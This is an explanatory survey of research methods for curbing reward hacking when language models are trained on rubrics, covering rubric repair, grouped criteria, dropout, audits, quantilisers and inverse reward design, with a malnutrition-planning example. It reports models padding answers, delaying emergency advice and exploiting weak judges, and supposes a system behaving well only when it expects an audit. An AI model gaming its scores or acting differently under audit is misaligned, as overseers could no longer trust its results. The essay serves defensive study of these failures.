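A model in training finds the gaps in a rubric by trial and error. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find them first. Their method, RubricArmor, takes a rubric that a language model wrote and repeats five steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fails the task in some serious way.
2. A judge checks that the answer really gets full marks.
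3. Another model, which can't see the rubric, checks that the failure is real and serious.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric.
5. The judge checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria are intact.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted repair. In one example, the original rubric requires only the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but puts it in Asia gets full marks. The same attack would expose a weakness in the district's criterion on therapeutic food, which any stated amount satisfies. A repair would require the amount to match the expected number of patients.

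The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, the original rubrics put the better answer first in 70.1% of pairs, the repaired rubrics in 77.1%, and the best rival method in 74.0%. When the attacker only described possible flaws, without writing a bad answer, the repaired rubrics reached 71.7%. A description is a weaker basis for a repair because the flaw may be imaginary, and the new criterion may then penalise good answers.

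The researchers also trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 requests from real chatbot users. The repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. On the difficult part of HealthBench, which was not used in training, one model's score rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with the repaired rubrics and to 29.6 with the original ones.

Repair may help less when the rubric writer is already good. On one group of tests, it raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%, but GLM-5.1's only from 85.4% to 86.3%. The attacker, the repairer and the model that confirms flaws were also copies of one model, so they probably share blind spots.

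### Criteria that must all hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets several easy points make up for missing the crucial one. In one case, a trained model's answer to a medical emergency advised calling 911 only after 2,165 characters.

The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if, for instance, the answer delays urgent care.

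Suppose the district's criteria on villages, food amounts and floods form one group, worth 18 of the 25 points. A plan that does everything except mention floods scored 0.84 when the points were summed. It would now lose all 18 of the group's points and score 7/25, or 0.28. Adding a paragraph on floods would raise its score by 0.72, but would add nothing to the score of a plan that also failed to say how much food the clinics need.

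The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. They measured its coverage, which is its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and its appropriateness, which is its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training.

| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
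| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping clearly helps, while shortening answers makes little difference. But ProRubric recovers less than half of the lost appropriateness. It still adds the group scores together, so padding an answer still raises its score. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

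Strict grouping may not be essential either. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did about as well, with 36.7 on appropriateness and 34.9 on coverage. Putting every criterion into a single group gave similar appropriateness but lower coverage. With a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers compared in training received identical rewards, so those sets provided no training signal.

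Training the model to imitate example answers from the same data, with no score to maximise, worked better than training it on any of these scores. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its coverage was about as high as with ProRubric. However, it lost nearly six points on a medical exam, while the model trained with ProRubric lost almost none.

### Revising the rubric during training

An adequate rubric may become inadequate as the model changes. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) first tested judges by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and having GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o mini still gave the credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 70%.

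One method has the judge give three marks on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest mark counts. Training pauses at intervals to update the rubric. Criteria that the model being trained fails unusually often gain weight, but an optional criterion can never outweigh an essential one. A language model rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A rewrite is kept only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on separate answers, and if a reviewer confirms that the requirement is the same.

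One of the tests, PubMedQA, contains medical research questions with known answers, so a higher score there can't come from pleasing a judge. The table shows the percentage correct. GRPO, the usual training algorithm in these experiments, compares several answers to the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
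| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 72.4 | 70.0 | 51.6 |
| Best of three other algorithms | 76.6 | 76.6 | 70.8 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 76.8 | 72.0 |

MetaRubric beats ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points, but the best other algorithm by less than 2. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of less than 2 points could be chance.

Fan and Yoon also trained a new model on the finished rubric from the start. On difficult HealthBench questions, it scored 9.0. The untrained model scored 8.8, ordinary training on the original rubric 10.6, and the full method 13.0. The final wording evidently suited the errors a model makes late in training, so an authority that bought a finished rubric of this kind couldn't expect the same benefit. The authority would also need a separate, fixed rubric to compare this year's planner with last year's.

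### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make scoring less predictable without changing the rubric's wording. At each training step, they randomly remove some of the criteria and score every answer to a request on those that remain. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. During training, they also used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score answers to separate test questions.

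The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

Dropout may help because it makes a lead that rests on one criterion more erratic than a lead spread across several. Suppose plan A leads by meeting one criterion worth 5 points, and plan B leads by meeting five criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both plans keep an average lead of 2.5 points. But A's lead is either 5 points or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while B's has a standard deviation of only 1.1. An erratic reward slows learning, so a model should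 learn a broad improvement faster than a trick that exploits one criterion.

However, the average leads shrink in the same proportion, so a trick that is advantageous without dropout remains advantageous with it. Consistent with this, the large model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure nearly the same thing, dropping each one independently half of the time removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together gave further gains in both subjects and at every model size.

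### Balancing the parts of a rubric

A rising total score can hide a decline on individual criteria. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on chat requests and found that the model's scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily while its total score rose, because more heavily weighted parts of the rubric drove the total.

The remedy sorts the criteria into a few dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. It measures how many standard deviations each answer is above or below the others on each dimension, and averages the dimensions equally. The table compares the remedy's average results late in training with those for ordinary training and for the better of two dropout rates.

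| | Ordinary | Dropout | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (Arena-Hard) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| Science exam (GPQA) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| Health (HealthBench) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

Adding balancing to dropout helped little on health, where the training rubrics were already the most balanced. Balancing made chat answers shorter, but they still grew by more than a third over the last 200 steps, as they did without it.

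When the researchers averaged the raw dimension scores without using the standard deviations, the chat result fell to 64.8, lower than with ordinary training, because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the average.

But in a humanitarian score, dividing by the spread can make a tiny difference count as much as a large one. If eight plans differ by 0.2 on malnutrition and by 0.01 on clean water, both differences count equally. Equal averaging also discards any weights people agreed on. That may be acceptable when scoring a chatbot's style, but the district's nurse, engineer and mother could reasonably object.

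### Adding more proxies

Shi and Knox recommend a varied set of proxies where a single one is easy to game. They reason that a system could then game them all at once only by doing roughly what the objective asks. They don't test this, but the earlier calculation about picking the highest-scoring of many plans shows when it should work.

Suppose each proxy equals a plan's true value plus an error, the true value and the error have the same variance, and the authority averages several proxies. The table shows how much of the winning plan's score reflects its true value.

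| Proxies averaged | Unrelated errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% |
| 100 | 99% | 66% |

With correlated errors, even an unlimited number of proxies would not get past 67%. The same nurses record clinic admissions, weights and sachet counts, so these three proxies can share errors. Burial records or an independent survey would add more, because their errors have other causes.

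A single very large error can also distort an average. If a spreadsheet mistake adds 100,000 to one of ten proxies, the average rises by 10,000, while the median barely changes.

Xia and colleagues combined their balanced rubric with a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. The reward model alone gave a chat score of 77.1, and adding the rubric raised this by about 1 point. When they first removed the part of the reward model's signal that the rubric could already explain, the gain was 2.5 points. This is some evidence for choosing proxies that add something new, though the test concerned overlap in what the proxies measure rather than in their flaws. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, combining several reward models also reduces gaming but doesn't eliminate it.

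### Measures held back from training

In several of these experiments, the researchers found the harm only because they had kept a measure out of training. In the medical dropout experiment, GPT-4o mini's score climbed to 72%, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, peaked at 31% and then fell. With GPT-4o mini alone, the experiment would have looked like steady progress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much, so the researchers used it on a test set every 20 steps instead of on every training answer.

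The authority could likewise send a separate team to measure children's arms in ten randomly chosen villages and leave the result out of the planner's score. If the planner had learned to improve only the recorded weights, the gap between those weights and the arm measurements would grow.

Such a measure becomes less reliable once it guides decisions. Suppose the authority saves 30 versions of a planner and keeps the one with the best result in the ten villages. If all 30 are equally good and each result has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's result will be about 2 points too high on average, even though no planner was trained on the measure. If engineers then adjust the training until the arm measurements improve, the measure becomes another target, and the planner may learn to exploit the measure's flaws.

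The remedy is to measure again in new villages after making the choice, and not to base any further choices on that result. This is expensive, so people are tempted to keep using the old villages.

### Random audits

An audit checks a random part of the results thoroughly. It deters cheating by someone who weighs up the consequences if

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from cheating

where the penalty includes everything the cheat loses, such as the payment itself.

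Suppose a supplier earns $5,000 for each percentage point of the district's score. Recording false weights for 300 children would raise the score from 40% to 60% and earn the supplier another $100,000. If there is a 10% chance that inspectors come, and they always detect the fraud, the penalty must exceed $1 million to make the fraud unprofitable on average. But inspectors who reweigh 50 of the 10,000 children have only a 78% chance of including at least one of the 300. This lowers the overall chance of getting caught to 7.8%, so the penalty must exceed about $1.3 million.

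A small supplier couldn't pay a penalty that large. The authority could instead raise the chance of inspection to 50%, which would lower the necessary penalty to about $260,000. Very large penalties are also unfair to honest suppliers if an audit is wrong, which could happen because a child's weight can easily change between the survey and the inspection.

Audits have reduced losses in real projects. In Benjamin Olken's field experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, published in 2007, raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Some money still went missing, and officials who expected an audit gave more of the jobs to their relatives, a practice auditors were less likely to penalise.

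An AI system has no money to lose, but during training the penalty can be a deduction from its reward. If a trick adds 0.2 to a plan's score and the authority audits one plan in 50, the deduction must exceed 10 to deter the trick, even though an honest plan can score at most 1.

GRPO limits the effect of larger penalties because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. If eight plans would score the same but one is penalised, that plan ends up about 2.6 standard deviations below the group's average, whether it loses 10 points or 1,000. The authority would therefore have to audit more plans or use a training method without this limit.

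Once a system is in use, the authority can switch it off, restrict what it may do or return to an earlier version. These measures stop the system from repeating the offence, but they deter it only if it can foresee them and acts to avoid them. Such a system might also behave well only when it expects an audit. The supplier pays any fine, and can respond by training and monitoring the system more carefully.

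### Stopping early

If a score improves with its goal at first but later diverges from it, the simplest defence is to stop training before that happens. In the dropout experiments, ordinary training of the large model peaked at 67.5 on science questions, as scored by the stronger judge, then averaged 50.4 late in training. Dropping half of the criteria raised the late average to 57.4. Stopping at the peak would have helped considerably more than dropout, even if the peak score was somewhat lucky. The two methods also work together, since the dropout run peaked at 69.8.

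Stopping at the right time requires a held-back measure or a substitute that is easier to obtain, such as the warning signal that Mahmoud and colleagues calculated from a model's own probabilities. There also has to be a good time to stop. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of retraining its medical models. With ProRubric, it fell more slowly, to 50.3 at the same point.

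A related method deducts points as the model's answers become less like those it gave before training. In the same paper, a strong enough deduction restored appropriateness, but only because the model had nearly stopped learning, and its coverage returned almost to its starting level.

### Settling for a good plan

A planner could also stop searching as soon as it finds a plan that scores well enough, say 0.8. This partly protects against strange plans that only a long search would find. But the planner could still game the score. If a photograph of a full granary is the easiest way to reach 0.8, the planner may well choose that.

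If a system accepts the first plan that scores at least 0.8, the outcome depends on where the plans come from. If they are drawn at random from the kind that human planners ordinarily write, and a tenth of those reach 0.8, the accepted plan is a random pick from the top tenth. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposed this random pick as a rule for AI systems and called it a *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the motivating example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

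A quantiliser ranks ordinary actions by score and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. An action in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as probable as it was, and the rest drop out. Since no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as probable,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

This holds however badly the score misses the harm, as long as harm can't be negative.

Suppose one ordinary plan in 1,000 is a disaster that leaves 500 children without food, and the others do no harm. An ordinary plan then leaves 0.5 children without food on average. With *q* = 0.1, the planner picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans in every 1,000. In the worst case the disaster is one of them, so its probability is 1 in 100 and the average rises to 5 children, ten times the ordinary figure. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring plan might choose the disaster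 every time, leaving 500 children without food.

When the score is reasonably good, caution means giving up some true value. In the earlier example with bell-curve errors, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans had a true value of about 2.3, while a random pick from the top tenth would average about 1.2. *when to use quantilization* explains that, for any limit on how much more probable an action may become, no other rule gets a higher expected score than quantilising.

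Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player could earn points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned from recordings of human play, and in all three tasks they did better than systems that simply maximised the flawed score. But they clearly beat imitation of the humans only in a hopping robot task, and only when *q* was 0.01. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

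Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on the score being too generous. If the score instead leaves out benefits that have no upper limit, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee.

The bound weakens over repeated choices. If a disaster requires a particular bad choice three months in a row, and the planner quantilises each month separately with *q* = 0.1, the disaster can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as probable. *Embedded Agency* raises the further question of where a trusted set of ordinary actions comes from. The old planning office's files would be a decent start for the district, but if that office always neglected the remote villages, the quantiliser would mostly neglect them too.

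### Treating the score as evidence

All of these methods still take the score as the thing to pursue, even if cautiously. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead treat it as a clue to what its designer wanted. The system assumes that the designer chose a score that would produce good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible true goal is:

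probability of goal given score ∝ probability that a designer with that goal writes this score × prior probability of goal

Suppose the authority wrote a score that counts only malnutrition, and tested it in districts where the water pumps were never at risk. That score could have come from a designer who cared only about malnutrition or from one who cared equally about malnutrition and water, because the same plans were best for both goals in those districts. If the two goals were equally probable before we saw the score, they are still equally probable afterwards.

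In a new district, plan A shuts down pumps to pay for food. It gains 0.3 on malnutrition and loses 0.4 on water. Plan B gains 0.2 on malnutrition and leaves the pumps alone.

| | Goal is malnutrition only | Goal is malnutrition plus water |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Plan B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A system that took the score literally would choose plan A, while one that is unsure of the goal would choose plan B, which is better on average and in the worst case. The second system could also ask the authority about the pumps. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes asking as the next step when uncertainty is high, and reports that the method reduced reward hacking in the original experiments.

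The inference depends on an assumption about designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the score they choose leads to roughly the best behaviour in the training environment. Gavi's $20 per reported child may not have met that condition even in the countries it was written for. The list of possible goals must also include the real one. If none of the listed goals took schools into account, the system would not be cautious about closing them. And if almost everything in a new district is unfamiliar, a cautious system may do very little.

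Designers can give a system more evidence of the goal they intend by writing a separate score for each environment, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes. For example, a nurse in a flood-prone village and a nurse in a dry village would each write a score for the village they know, and the system would infer a goal that fits both scores.

### How the methods compare

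The rubric experiments trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than the systems an authority would probably use in late 2026. A more capable planner could find ways to game the score that these models never tried. The last column of the table shows what kind of result each method has been tested on.

| Method | Main cost | Gaming it is best against | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
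| Attack and repair | Many model calls per rubric, once | Missing or vague criteria | Written answers |
| Grouped criteria | Sorting and rewriting each rubric, once | Easy points that make up for a crucial failure | Written answers |
| Revision during training | Extra judging and review throughout | Credit for content that isn't there | Written answers, some with known correct answers |
| Random dropping | Almost none | Tricks that exploit one criterion | Written answers |
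| Balanced dimensions | Sorting criteria, and giving up agreed weights | Neglect of lightly weighted qualities | Written answers, some with known correct answers |
| Varied proxies | More data collection | Flaws that only one proxy has | Written answers |
| Held-back measure | A stronger judge or a separate survey | Detects most kinds but prevents none by itself | Written answers |
| Random audits | Inspectors' time and travel | False records | Real road projects |
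| Stopping early | A held-back measure or a warning signal | Gaming that appears late in training | Written answers |
| Quantilising | Some lost benefit, and a trusted set of ordinary actions | Extreme or unusual plans | Simulated tasks |
| Inverse reward design | A list of possible goals, and slower action | Side effects in unfamiliar situations | Simulated tasks |

An authority can combine several of these methods, but some of them draw on the same evidence. Deciding when to stop training, choosing between two rubrics and accepting a revision all require a held-back measure, and each decision makes that measure a little less reliable as an independent check. An authority that used one set of village surveys for all three decisions would need to survey other villages to learn how many children were still malnourished.
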